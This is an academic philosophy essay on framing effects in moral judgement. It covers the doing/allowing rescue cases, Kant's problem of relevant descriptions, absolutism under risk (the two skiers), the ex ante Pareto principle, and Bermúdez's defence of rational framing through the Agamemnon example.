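Whether a difference between two *acts* matters is a more difficult question, and the best-known dispute about framing in ethics concerns a pair of rescues. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He discussed two cases that come from the philosopher Philippa Foot:

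- In Rescue I, we can save either five people who are drowning in one place or one person who is drowning in another, but not all six.
- In Rescue II, we can reach five people in danger only by driving over someone who is trapped on the road, which would kill him. If we stay where we are, he will survive.

Most people think that we may save the five in Rescue I but not in Rescue II, although in each case five people live and one dies if we go to the five. Quinn took the difference in our verdicts to reflect a moral difference, which he explained in terms of people's rights. On his view, "saving five at the cost of one" is an incomplete description that fits both acts, only one of which is right.

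Tamara Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, argued that we can explain these intuitions without supposing any such moral difference. She drew on prospect theory, the account of gains and losses that Kahneman and Tversky applied to the disease problem. In Rescue I, everyone is about to drown, so we take their deaths as the starting point. Saving someone then counts as a gain, and leaving someone to drown is only a missed gain. In Rescue II, the man on the road will live unless we drive over him, so we take his survival as the starting point and count his death as a loss. People give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In a survey that Colombo (2018) describes in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, people wanted more money for giving up a knee than as compensation for not getting a lost knee back. Horowitz suggests that this habit, which is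 not specifically moral, makes killing the man seem worse than leaving someone to drown.

If so, the intuitions are poor evidence for Quinn's doctrine. But the habit may not be strong enough to produce them. If value again grows with the square root of the number of lives, saving five people is worth about 2.2 times as much as saving one, so the loss of the man on the road would have to count for more than 2.2 times a gain of the same size. In experiments with money, the ratio tends to be about two, which is not far off. With twenty people to save, however, the ratio would have to be about 4.5, and many people would still refuse to run the man over. Either losses of life weigh far more heavily than losses of money, or something else contributes to the verdict.

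The rescues also differ from the disease problem, in which the starting point changes with the wording although the facts stay the same. In the rescues, the man on the road is safe if we do nothing and the swimmer is not, however the cases are worded. Even if people judge the rescues relative to a starting point, they are responding to a fact about the victim's situation, so this is not a framing effect. They may be wrong to think that the fact matters.

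The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Horowitz's article the year it appeared and returned to the subject in *Intricate Ethics* (2007). In Colombo's account of the later book, Kamm argues that the distinction between losing and failing to gain is not the same as the distinction between harming and not aiding. The first concerns where a person ends up compared with where he started, and the second concerns the agent's part in that outcome. A bystander who leaves a swimmer to drown only fails to aid him, yet the swimmer loses his life. Someone can also harm a man who has been blind from birth by destroying a medicine on its way to him, even though the man loses nothing he had.

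The disease problem supports Kamm here. The disease causes the deaths under every programme, and the official who chooses a programme fails to aid those who die. The wording changes only whether the deaths look like gains he did not provide or losses he did not prevent. People's preferences still reverse, so sensitivity to losses can affect judgements even when the options don't differ in whether they harm or fail to aid. This doesn't show that the difference between harming and not aiding can affect judgements without sensitivity to losses, so Horowitz's explanation of the rescues could still be right even though the distinctions differ in principle.

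To test Horowitz's explanation, we would need cases that differ only in whether the agent harms someone or fails to aid him, with equal gains and losses. Colombo notes that such cases are hard to construct. Drowning someone and leaving him to drown seem to involve the same loss, but Horowitz could answer that a person who is already drowning has death as his starting point. The starting point then seems to depend on what will happen to the person if the agent does nothing, which is very close to the distinction Horowitz wants to explain away. Perhaps we treat the trapped man's life as the starting point *because* we think we have no right to take it.

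Colombo defends an explanation of roughly this kind for the disease problem. On her hypothesis, readers of the version about lives saved see themselves as doing good while allowing some deaths, whereas readers of the version about deaths see themselves as causing them, and people take risks to avoid doing harm but not to avoid allowing it. Kamm holds that anyone who thinks carefully will see that both versions involve only allowing harm. Colombo objects that Kamm reaches this conclusion only by starting from a definition of harming as intruding on someone's body or possessions, when the definition was supposed to come from our intuitions about cases. But Colombo describes the programme in the version about deaths as "killing" 400 people, while the wording that Tversky and Kahneman used says only that 400 people will die. A reader who takes this to mean that the official kills them has misunderstood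 what the programme does, and we can correct that mistake without consulting anyone's intuitions.

In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, Mark van Roojen (1999) raised a different objection to Horowitz, arguing that she had misunderstood how reflection bears on intuitive judgements. Many moral philosophers aim at reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. On this method, an intuition about Rescue II is only a starting point. The person also asks whether the feature that seems to have produced it ought to affect her verdict, and she may then keep the intuition or discard it. A psychological explanation of the intuition helps her identify what she is responding to, but she must still decide whether it ought to affect her verdict.

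The rescues and the disease problem plausibly fare differently when people compare the two versions of each. When people see that programmes A and C are the same, they can find nothing about the programmes themselves to support their switch. When they see Rescue I and Rescue II side by side, the numbers are obviously equal, and most still think that running someone over is worse. This gives Quinn some support, but less than it might seem, because many people also endorse their own framing effects after comparing the two versions. The fact that people still draw a distinction is therefore not enough to show that it matters. They need to be able to say why it matters, as Quinn tried to do with his account of rights.

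### Changing "Jim" to "you"

Philosophers sometimes disagree even about whether experimenters have changed a fact. In a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. In an experiment by Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, some participants read about Jim and others read the same story about "you". Philosophers were more likely to think the shooting obligatory when the story was about "you", whereas non-philosophers were more likely to think so when it was about Jim.

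The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect because he considers the agent's identity morally irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton is highly sceptical. Participants know almost nothing about Jim but a great deal about themselves, including how they feel about killing, what their motives would be and whether they could go through with it. They may also have a good idea of how the shooting would affect them afterwards. These things can be morally relevant, so participants who answer differently about themselves than about Jim may have judged a case with different facts.

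Changing the pronoun changes who does the shooting, so it changes a fact and not strictly the frame, and we have to ask whether that fact matters. By Hare's principle of universalizability, it cannot justify a different verdict by itself, because being me is not a universal property. If I think Jim ought to shoot, I have to think the same of myself unless I can point to something about me that would also have excused Jim. Sinnott-Armstrong is therefore right that identity alone makes no difference, and Demaree-Cotton is right that a change of identity usually brings other changes with it.

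Her explanation is incomplete, because philosophers and other people probably make many of the same assumptions about themselves, such as that killing a captive would haunt them, yet the pronoun moved their answers in opposite directions. At least one group must have been responding to something else, or the groups disagree about what the extra facts imply. An experimenter could investigate this by describing Jim as having the feelings and abilities that participants report in themselves. If the pronoun still changed their answers, the difference would be much harder to defend.

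The one legitimate reason for treating oneself differently is an ethical commitment to a higher standard than one would demand of others. A person may resolve to do what she thinks nobody is obliged to do. But the participants in this experiment were answering a question about obligation.

### Being unsure whether a difference matters

Few people can be certain whether a distinction such as Quinn's is relevant. Consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and nearly all their opponents disagree (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Someone who has followed the argument might reasonably divide her credence between the two views.

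Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that killing is worse than letting die and 0.4 that they are equally bad. Suppose also that we can put both views on one scale, on which letting someone die has a choiceworthiness of −4.

| Act | Killing is worse (credence 0.6) | Killing is no worse (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing one person | −10 | −4 | −7.6 |
| Letting one person die | −4 | −4 | −4 |

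The expected choiceworthiness of killing is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−4) = −7.6. The gap of 3.6 between the acts is her credence that the distinction matters (0.6) multiplied by how much it would matter if it did (6). So she can act without first deciding whether two cases pose the same moral question. The more likely she thinks it is that the difference between them is relevant, the more differently she can treat them.

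This can lead her to act against the view she finds more likely. If the badness of deaths adds up, leaving five people to die comes to −20, and killing one person to save them is better even on the view that killing is worse than letting die. That view would have to put killing below −20 to reach Quinn's verdict on Rescue II. If it put killing at −25, someone who was sure of it would not drive over the man on the road. Our agent has a credence of only 0.6 in it, so for her the expected choiceworthiness of killing is 0.6 × (−25) + 0.4 × (−4) = −16.6. That is better than −20, so she maximises expected choiceworthiness by driving over him.

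The agent's uncertainty justifies assigning different values only to different acts. When a doctor switches off a patient's ventilator, some people call it killing and others call it letting the patient die. If the agent values the act at −7.6 when she hears it called killing and at −4 when she hears it called letting die, she has given one act two values. Her credence of 0.6 that killing differs morally from letting die does not justify this, because both descriptions refer to the same act.

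She may be unsure how to classify the act. Let *p* be her credence that switching off the ventilator is killing in whatever sense matters morally, and suppose that this is independent of her doubt about whether killing is worse. The probability that the act is a killing and that this makes it worse by 6 is then 0.6 × *p*, so its expected choiceworthiness is −4 − 3.6*p*. If she thinks the two classifications are equally likely, this comes to −5.8, whichever word her colleagues use. Their choice of word should change this figure only if it gives her a reason to revise *p*, as it might if they knew more than she does about how the patient would die. The act's new value would also be the same under both names.

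## Moral principles whose verdicts depend on description

In Gold and List's model, an agent's verdict varies with the order of her thoughts because she holds two conflicting principles. But a single principle can also make her verdict vary, since some principles give different verdicts on the same act under different true descriptions. Someone who applies such a principle without error may judge an act in two ways, even though she knows it is the same act. Such principles include Kant's test of universal law, some absolute prohibitions on killing the innocent, and the principle that we should choose whatever is better in expectation for everyone.

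### Kant's test and the wording of the maxim

Immanuel Kant held that a person should act only on a maxim that she could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which she acts, and a full statement of it includes what she will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant considers a man whose maxim is to increase his wealth by any safe means. The man is holding a deposit whose owner has died without leaving a record of it. Kant argues that a universal law allowing anyone to deny a deposit that nobody can prove would destroy itself, because nobody would make deposits any more, and so the man may not keep the money.

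But if the owner had red hair and made the deposit on the first of April, the man could instead state his maxim as "deny unprovable deposits that red-haired people made on the first of April". If everyone acted on that, people would still make deposits, though red-haired people might avoid making them on that date. Both the broad and the narrow maxim accurately describe what the man is doing, but only the narrow one passes the test.

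This is known as the problem of relevant descriptions. Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. She thought Kant condemned lying so strictly that he overlooked fuller descriptions of a lie, such as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances", which may be just as accurate and relevant. A maxim of lying whenever it is convenient would fail Kant's test, because nobody would believe anyone if everyone followed it, but a maxim of lying to hide someone from a murderer might pass. Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, who said people should follow a rule based on utility when an act falls under exactly one, and calculate the consequences when it falls under several or none. She replied that we can describe almost any act so that it falls under several.

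Anscombe's remarks about a grocer's bill suggest that no list of relevant descriptions would be complete. If I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them, I normally owe him money. Exceptional circumstances can change this, and she argued that no theory can provide for all of them, since we can always imagine a further circumstance that would alter the case again. The same is presumably true of what counts as a lie or a theft.

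Onora O'Neill defended Kant in *Acting on Principle* (1975) without giving a list. On her reading, the test applies to the maxim the agent acts on, and the agent's intention determines that maxim, however the agent or anyone else describes the act. The man in Kant's example would have kept the money whatever the colour of the owner's hair, so hair colour is not part of his maxim. O'Neill later added that a maxim is the principle underlying a person's more specific intentions. A host who offers a visitor coffee may be acting on a principle of making visitors welcome, and would have offered tea to someone who preferred it.

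If O'Neill is right, Kant's test is compatible with description invariance. Two people who outwardly do the same thing may get different verdicts because their intentions differ, and those intentions are facts about them. A theory can therefore assess an act under the description its agent had in mind and still give it the same verdict however other people describe it.

The repair has problems, though. A man with a strange superstition might really be willing to cheat only red-haired people who made deposits on the first of April, and his maxim would pass. The test may also leave out whatever the agent overlooks. In 1956 Anscombe opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Signing such an order is both putting ink on paper and killing a great many innocent people. If a leader thinks of it only as ending a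 war, the deaths are not part of his maxim, and it is hard to see how we could condemn him for them by testing that maxim.

Framing can also affect the intention an agent forms before she acts. An employee whose colleague asks her to "help a friend" may form a different intention, and so test a different maxim, than if he had asked her to "mislead the auditor". Kant doubted that people can know whether they have acted from duty or from self-interest, so she may not be able to tell which maxim is hers. O'Neill's reply gives each act one verdict, but the agent may be unable to find out what it is.

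### The two skiers

An absolute prohibition on killing the innocent applies however many lives a killing would save, but it is hard to apply when nobody is certain who is innocent. It rules out almost everything if it covers every act with any chance of killing an innocent person, and almost nothing if it covers only acts that are certain to do so. Huemer (2010) warns in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that absolutist theories are in danger of becoming absurdly demanding or irrelevant in these ways, or else of permitting each of two acts while forbidding the pair.

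An obvious compromise is to permit killing only when the target is sufficiently likely to be guilty, but this faces the danger about pairs. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers coming down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless a marksman shoots him first. The skiers may be doing this deliberately, or they may not know of the danger. The marksman believes she ought to kill a guilty attacker to save his victims but must never kill an innocent person.

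Suppose that she may shoot only if she is at least 95% sure that her target is guilty. She is 96% sure of each skier's guilt, and the probabilities are independent. So she ought to shoot each skier. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so if she thinks of shooting both as one act, she may not do it. With ten skiers, the probability that all are guilty would be only about 66%.

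Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, replies that the marksman should apply the threshold only to simple options. Whether she may do two things together then follows from whether she may do each, so since she may shoot each skier, she may shoot both. This fits absolutist theories, which don't allow trade-offs between one choice and another. Under these theories, someone may not tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

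Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this and supposed that she could kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney answers that she would still be making two choices. For example, a device might have four buttons: one sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, a third does both, and the last does neither. Someone who presses a button makes one movement but two choices, because she can control the lie and the theft independently.

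But suppose the marksman can *only* shoot both skiers with one bullet or leave both alone. She then has one choice to make, and the threshold forbids the shot. So she may kill both skiers with one bullet if she could also have shot them separately, but not otherwise. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, and has no worked-out account of how to count choices.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, avoid having to count them by arguing that moral constraints protect individual persons, not sums of persons, so the marksman should not pool the risks. Each skier has a claim that she not shoot him unless she is sure enough of his guilt, and she is sure enough of each skier's guilt. It doesn't matter how many bullets she uses or whether she could have shot the skiers separately. This seems the better reply for someone who wants to keep both the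 prohibition and the threshold.

It also has a serious drawback. Suppose there are 25 skiers and the marksman knows that exactly one of them is innocent, but not which. Each is 96% likely to be guilty, so the threshold allows her to shoot any one of them. If she considers each person separately, it allows her to shoot them all, even though she is then certain to kill an innocent person. Tarsney uses a similar case, with 1,000 targets of whom ten are innocent, as a late step in an argument against absolutism. The argument starts with a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten people. It moves by steps that each seem too small to matter, and ends with someone knowingly killing ten innocent people whose names she knows.

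If the marksman learned the innocent skier's name, she could no longer permissibly shoot him. But she can already refer to him as "the innocent skier", and under that description the probability that he is guilty is zero. Aboodi and colleagues consider persons one at a time, so the verdict no longer depends on how we group acts, but it may still depend on how we refer to each person.

We can remove both kinds of dependence by replacing the threshold with a finite penalty for killing an innocent person. If each life saved counts for 1 and killing a guilty attacker counts for nothing, a penalty of 200 reproduces the 95% threshold, because a 5% chance of the penalty cancels the ten lives saved. At 96%, each shot is worth 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2, so two shots are worth 4 whether or not the marksman counts them as one act. Shooting all 25 skiers is worth 25 × 2 = 50. If she thinks of them as 24 guilty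 skiers and one innocent one, the total is 24 × 10 + (10 − 200), which is also 50.

However, this gives up the absolute prohibition. With a penalty of 200, the marksman should kill someone she knows to be innocent if it would save 201 people. Tarsney thinks the approach abandons most of what made theories with moral constraints distinctive. Someone who never believed in exceptionless prohibitions will find this loss easy to accept.

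### What is better for everyone

The ex ante Pareto principle applies to policies whose results are uncertain. It forbids choosing a policy when an available alternative is *ex ante Pareto superior*, meaning that the alternative gives everyone at least as much expected welfare and gives someone more. The principle looks very hard to reject, since nobody seems to have grounds to complain about a choice that leaves no one with worse prospects.

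Suppose we can either do nothing, which leaves Ann and Ben both at 0 units of welfare, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 units and takes 6 from the other.

| Person affected by the toss | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Ben | −6 | 10 | 2 |
| The winner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The loser | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Ann and Ben each expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2, so for each of them tossing the coin is better than doing nothing. But we can also describe them as the winner and the loser, without knowing which is which. The loser expects −6 and would be better off if we did nothing. Under these descriptions the toss is not better for both people, although the toss and the people are the same.

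Anna Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argued from cases of this kind that the concept of Pareto superiority is not well defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we designate her. Her argument draws on Gottlob Frege's puzzle about cases like that of Fisher's history student, who could reasonably believe something about Cicero that he did not believe about Tully. Credences can also differ between two names for the same person, so expected welfare, which depends on credences, can differ too.

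In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani considers a coin that has already landed out of sight under a sofa. "The loser" then refers to an actual person, which avoids the worry that it refers to no one until the coin lands. Someone who has looked at the coin could show us photographs of the loser and tell us about his or her life, so we might come to know far more about "the loser" than about "Ann" or "Ben". Mahtani argues that we can construct rival designations like these in almost any case that involves uncertainty and more than one person.

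Mahtani objects to stipulating that ordinary names are the right designations, because picking a privileged set is itself a moral choice, and the principle was supposed to express only a concern for each person's prospects. Using whichever designations we know most about doesn't work either, because learning some trivial fact about "the loser" could then change which policies the principle allows.

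Mahtani considers two ways of completing the definition. If a policy is superior whenever it is better under *at least one* suitable set of designations, the principle becomes a form of utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives one person 6 units, another 2, and four others 1 each. We can use a hidden die roll to define six labels, each equally likely to belong to any of the six people, so that each label's holder has an expected 12/6 = 2 units. Any policy with a higher expected total is then better for the holder of every label, however unequally it divides the units among the people.

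Mahtani prefers the stricter definition, on which a policy is superior only if it is better under *every* suitable set of designations. The coin toss is then not superior to doing nothing, whatever we call Ann and Ben. But the stricter principle rules out much less. In one of her examples, a risky policy gives Martha 9 units if a coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, while a safe policy gives her 4 either way. Neil gets 15 whatever happens. Martha expects 4.5 from the risky policy, so it seems better for her and no worse for Neil. But the person who is Neil if the coin landed heads and Martha if it landed tails expects 7.5 from the risky policy and 9.5 from the safe one, so the risky policy is not superior.

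The stricter principle also gives no support to some lotteries that seem fair. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, describes two patients and a single dose of medicine that does almost no good if a doctor splits it. Both patients would prefer a coin toss for the whole dose. But if we call the patient who will get it "Ms Lucky" and the other "Ms Unlucky", the toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than a split, so it is no longer better for both patients. Bovens concludes that the requirement is too strong, since the principle should not stop supporting the toss merely because we introduce two new names. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, accepts that the principle gives no verdict in such cases but denies that we can go back to the old version, which she considers incoherent.

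Others think the ordinary principle can survive. Johan Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk, in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), propose a solution similar to a standard one for a related puzzle in the logic of knowledge. One could also admit that the choice of designations is a moral one and defend it. This would be awkward for economists who value the principle for assuming so little, but moral philosophers make such choices all the time. The defence would need to explain why Ann's prospects matter in a way that the loser's do not, even though Ann may be the loser.

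### Whether to blame the principle or invariance

The decision-maker does nothing wrong in expecting 2 for Ann and −6 for the loser, because she doesn't know whether they are the same person. Fisher's exception for ignorance allows these two expectations, but not two verdicts on the toss, since she knows that there is only one toss however she lists the people it affects. Nor does the exception cover the marksman, who knows that shooting both skiers consists of shooting one and shooting the other.

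If rewording an act cannot change whether it is right, a principle that makes its rightness depend on the wording must be false or incomplete. The Pareto principle forbids doing nothing when we refer to Ann and Ben by name, but leaves the choice open when we refer to them as the winner and the loser. It never recommends opposite policies here, but the toss cannot both be and not be superior to doing nothing, so the principle's definition of "superior" still needs completing.

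One could instead reject invariance and say that the marksman may shoot both skiers under one description but not under another. This would not help her, because she must either shoot or not, and both descriptions are true when she chooses. Philosophers who defend these principles generally try to specify the right description or remove the dependence on description rather than accept both verdicts, which suggests that they too treat the dependence as a defect.

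Invariance requires only that a principle, once fully stated, give one verdict on one act, so it is not unfair to theories that do not simply add up value. O'Neill's version of Kant's test adds nothing up, and Mahtani's stricter Pareto principle still requires a comparison for each person. A finite penalty and a sum of expected welfare meet the requirement easily, because a total stays the same however we divide it, whereas thresholds and comparisons between persons need repairs. Choosing between the possible repairs takes moral argument about what the principle was meant to protect.

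## Arguments that frame-dependent evaluation can be rational

It makes sense to repair a principle whose verdicts vary with description only if the variation is a fault, and the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez denies that it always is. In *Agamemnon and Climate Change* (2020), a chapter of his book *Frame It Again*, he argues that a person can rationally evaluate one outcome differently under different descriptions. He defended the view again in *Rational framing effects* (2022), the lead article in an issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The journal prints long articles with short replies from other researchers, and this article drew 27 replies.

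Fisher excuses an agent who evaluates one thing in two ways only if the agent doesn't know something relevant. Bermúdez defends agents who do this while knowing that both descriptions fit the same outcome. If he is right, rationality does not require description invariance, even of people who know all the facts.

### Agamemnon's preferences

His main example comes from Aeschylus. The Greek fleet is on its way to Troy, but the winds are keeping it at Aulis. A seer announces that the goddess Artemis will let it sail only if the commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He has two options, which are to kill her or to abandon the expedition, but he thinks about them under three descriptions:

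- **A:** following Artemis's will
- **B:** failing his ships and his people
- **C:** murdering his daughter

Bermúdez calls preferences quasi-cyclical when someone prefers A to B and B to C while knowing that A and C are the same outcome under two descriptions. Agamemnon, for example, prefers obeying the goddess (A) to deserting his allies (B), because he thinks a commander should do his duty to both. But he prefers deserting his allies to murdering his child (C), because no military failure is as bad as that. He knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his child are the same act.

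Ordinary cyclical preferences involve at least three outcomes, and a further preference completes the cycle. Maurice, for example, could not settle between home, Rome and the mountains. Agamemnon has only two outcomes to choose between and need not prefer C to A. His knowledge that A and C are the same outcome completes the cycle instead.

The two patterns also expose people to different kinds of exploitation. A trader could offer Maurice a series of swaps, each for a small fee, until he was back where he started with less money. To exploit Agamemnon, the trader would have to change the description between swaps, talking about Artemis when selling him the sacrifice and about Iphigenia when buying it back. Whoever chooses the descriptions can therefore exploit an agent with quasi-cyclical preferences, unless the agent can keep both descriptions in mind.

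Bermúdez's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Describing an outcome in a certain way draws attention to some of its features, and those features can be genuine reasons for or against it.
2. A careful person considers an important choice under several descriptions, because she might otherwise miss some of the reasons.
3. The reasons and emotions that are prominent under one description can justify a preference, and those that are prominent under another can justify the opposite preference.
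4. Knowing that both descriptions fit one outcome does not oblige her to merge the two evaluations, because there may be no neutral standpoint from which to do so.
5. So she can rationally have quasi-cyclical preferences.

Bermúdez defends only some framing effects. He distinguishes simple cases, such as the disease problem, where the wording primes a response to risk, from complicated ones, where it brings out reasons that the agent can reflect on. One of his complicated cases is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty to King Duncan than murder him, but would rather "bravely take the throne" than do his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering Duncan.

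The first two steps are hard to dispute. A commander who thought only about the fleet, or only about his daughter, would be deciding badly. Most of Bermúdez's critics accept these steps but object to the move from reasons to preferences, or to the claim that the agent may hold two evaluations without combining them.

### Whether Agamemnon has these preferences

Several critics deny that Agamemnon's preferences conflict. Lau (2022), in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* ("farming" is a misprint for "framing"), argues that they hold only *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Someone may prefer large flats to small ones and cheap flats to expensive ones, other things being equal, and these preferences don't become inconsistent when she finds a flat that is both large and expensive. Similarly, Agamemnon prefers obeying a goddess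 to failing his people, as long as obedience has no terrible consequences. At Aulis it does, so we cannot infer from this general preference whether he prefers the sacrifice.

Bermúdez's description of the case suggests a reply. Agamemnon knows exactly what Artemis has asked for, so his preference for following her will is about this particular act, not obedience in general. But if that preference already takes full account of Iphigenia's death, it is hard to see why calling the act "murdering his daughter" should reverse it. If he knows she will die but hasn't given her death its due weight, his preference leaves something out, as Lau suspects.

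In another of the commentaries, *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations*, Francesco Guala makes a related complaint about the word "preference". Economists generally use it for an all-things-considered ranking, made after a person has weighed everything she cares about. Agamemnon has reasons both for and against sacrificing his daughter, and he feels both piety and horror. Neither a reason nor an emotion is yet a preference in this sense, and it is normal for reasons to conflict. Bernard Williams similarly argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that someone who acts for the best can still reasonably regret what she had to do. Agamemnon could therefore still feel horror even if he had a settled preference for the sacrifice.

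In Bermúdez's defence, one can say that Agamemnon's two attitudes are dispositions to choose as well as recognitions of reasons. He is ready to give the order while he thinks about the fleet, and ready to send Iphigenia home while he thinks about her. A disposition to choose is a large part of what economists mean by a preference. Agamemnon keeps changing his mind, as people in desperate situations often do, which shows that quasi-cyclical preferences can exist. They may not be rational, however, because each disposition seems to depend on his not thinking very hard about what he was considering a moment ago.

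### Trade-offs between aspects

In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue from an economic perspective that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over *aspects* of outcomes, and that framing affects the decision through ordinary trade-offs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Agamemnon values obeying Artemis at 8, his daughter's death at −10, and failing his people at −5.

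| What Agamemnon evaluates | Value |
|---|---|
| Obeying Artemis (an aspect of the sacrifice) | 8 |
| Failing his ships and people | −5 |
| Killing his daughter (an aspect of the sacrifice) | −10 |
| The sacrifice as a whole | 8 − 10 = −2 |

The aspects fall in Bermúdez's order, with obedience above failure and failure above Agamemnon killing his daughter. The evaluation is still consistent, because the sacrifice as a whole has one value, −2, and is better than failing his people. If the death counted for −15, the aspects would keep the same order, but the sacrifice would total −7 and he ought to refuse. So the pattern Bermúdez describes is compatible with either decision and does not require two evaluations of either option.

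The sum assumes that each aspect's value stays the same when the others change. Weisel and Zultan accept that framing can alter how people perceive a particular aspect when its effects do not decompose into separate parts. Agamemnon might value obedience to Artemis at 8 when he thinks of her as a just goddess, and at much less once he dwells on her demand for a child's life. If so, he has to judge the act as a whole, because adding up separate aspects would overvalue obedience. This limits when the values can be added, but it does not justify the two evaluations, because if the demand makes obedience less valuable, it also does so under the description "following Artemis's will".

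A defender of Bermúdez could say that the objects of preference are outcomes *under descriptions*, rather than outcomes themselves. For Agamemnon, following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are then different objects, and the ranking A, B, C is transitive. Lau similarly suggests that if we include frames among the objects of choice, we can accept that some framing effects are rational without rejecting *extensionality* (another name for description invariance).

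People can sometimes choose a frame. A recovering alcoholic can decide to think of a drink as the end of eight months' sobriety rather than as a way to relax, and Bermúdez devotes a chapter of his book to this kind of self-control. Thinking of the drink that way is a mental act with its own effects, so it makes sense to prefer it. But Agamemnon would follow Artemis's will and murder his daughter in the same act, so he can choose only which description to think about. By Broome's test, the descriptions give him no reason to rank the killing under one description above the same killing under the other, though he might find it more bearable under one of them.

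### Evaluating the act under both descriptions

Since Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit the sacrifice, he could combine them. His options would then be "killing my daughter, as Artemis demands, so that the fleet can sail" and "sparing my daughter, against Artemis's demand, and failing the fleet". He could rank these two and ignore the shorter descriptions, which emphasize one consideration over the other.

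Bermúdez doubts that people can always do this. The last chapter of his book is about what he calls "non-Archimedean" reasoning. An Archimedean point is a place to stand outside everything one is trying to move, and he thinks that in a hard moral conflict there may be no such place outside all the frames. Any sentence about the sacrifice has to put something first, and words like "killing", "sacrifice" and "demand" all have moral connotations.

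The combined description can be useful even if its wording is not neutral, as long as it mentions everything that matters. The framing effect disappeared when Mandel stated the sure option in full, even though his sentence still had to mention either the survivors or the dead first. Agamemnon can reverse the clauses, or replace "killing" with a word he finds less loaded, and see whether his answer changes. If it does, that shows he is not yet weighing the reasons consistently, not that two opposite answers are correct.

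A better point for Bermúdez is that someone who combines the descriptions may still be unable to rank the options, even with all the reasons in front of them. Perhaps there is sometimes no ranking to find.

### When neither option is better

Two of the commentaries, *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* and *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, approach the problem through incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues also used incomplete preferences to defend choices that vary with the frame.

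Suppose a nurse must choose between spending a year with her dying father and staying at a clinic that is short of staff. Being with her father scores 10 points for family, and staying scores 10 points for her patients. She cannot say exactly how much family should count. She thinks any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is reasonable, but rejects lower weights as callous and higher ones as neglectful of the patients. On this model, one option is better than another only if it scores higher at every reasonable weight. The last row of the table adds the possibility of finding a part-time replacement, who is worth 1 point to the patients.

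| Option | Score if family has weight 0.4 | Score if family has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the clinic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Go to her father | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Go, and find a part-time replacement | 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 | 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 |

Staying scores higher at one end of the range and going scores higher at the other, so neither is better. They are not equally good either, because if they were, any improvement to one would make it the better option. Going and finding a replacement is better than simply going, but at a weight of 0.4 it still scores less than staying. When a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other, Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this as the mark of options that cannot be rationally ranked, which philosophers call incomparable or incommensurable.

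When her brother talks about "leaving Dad to die among strangers", the nurse thinks mostly about her father and decides to go. If her manager had spoken first, about "walking out on forty patients", she would have stayed. Her choice depends on the frame, but she need not have made a mistake in either case, since in both she can judge that neither option is better and that she may take either. She has to do something and her reasons don't determine what, so it seems harmless for the last conversation to determine her choice.

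Incomplete preferences explain much of what is attractive in Bermúdez's examples without requiring anyone to hold contrary preferences. Bermúdez can reply that an agent with incomplete preferences has no preference between the options, whereas Agamemnon has strong preferences. But someone can feel strongly about both sides of a question and still have no overall ranking. The nurse might weep at the thought of either option because she would lose so much whichever she chose, and we should expect such strong feelings if the options are incomparable.

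As in the disease problem, this defends her choices but not contrary verdicts about what she ought to do. If the options are incomparable, she would be wrong to tell her brother "I ought to go" or to tell her manager "I ought to stay", though she could truthfully say "I've decided to go". People easily go from saying they have decided to do something to saying they ought to do it, perhaps because they are uncomfortable making a sacrifice for something that was merely permitted.

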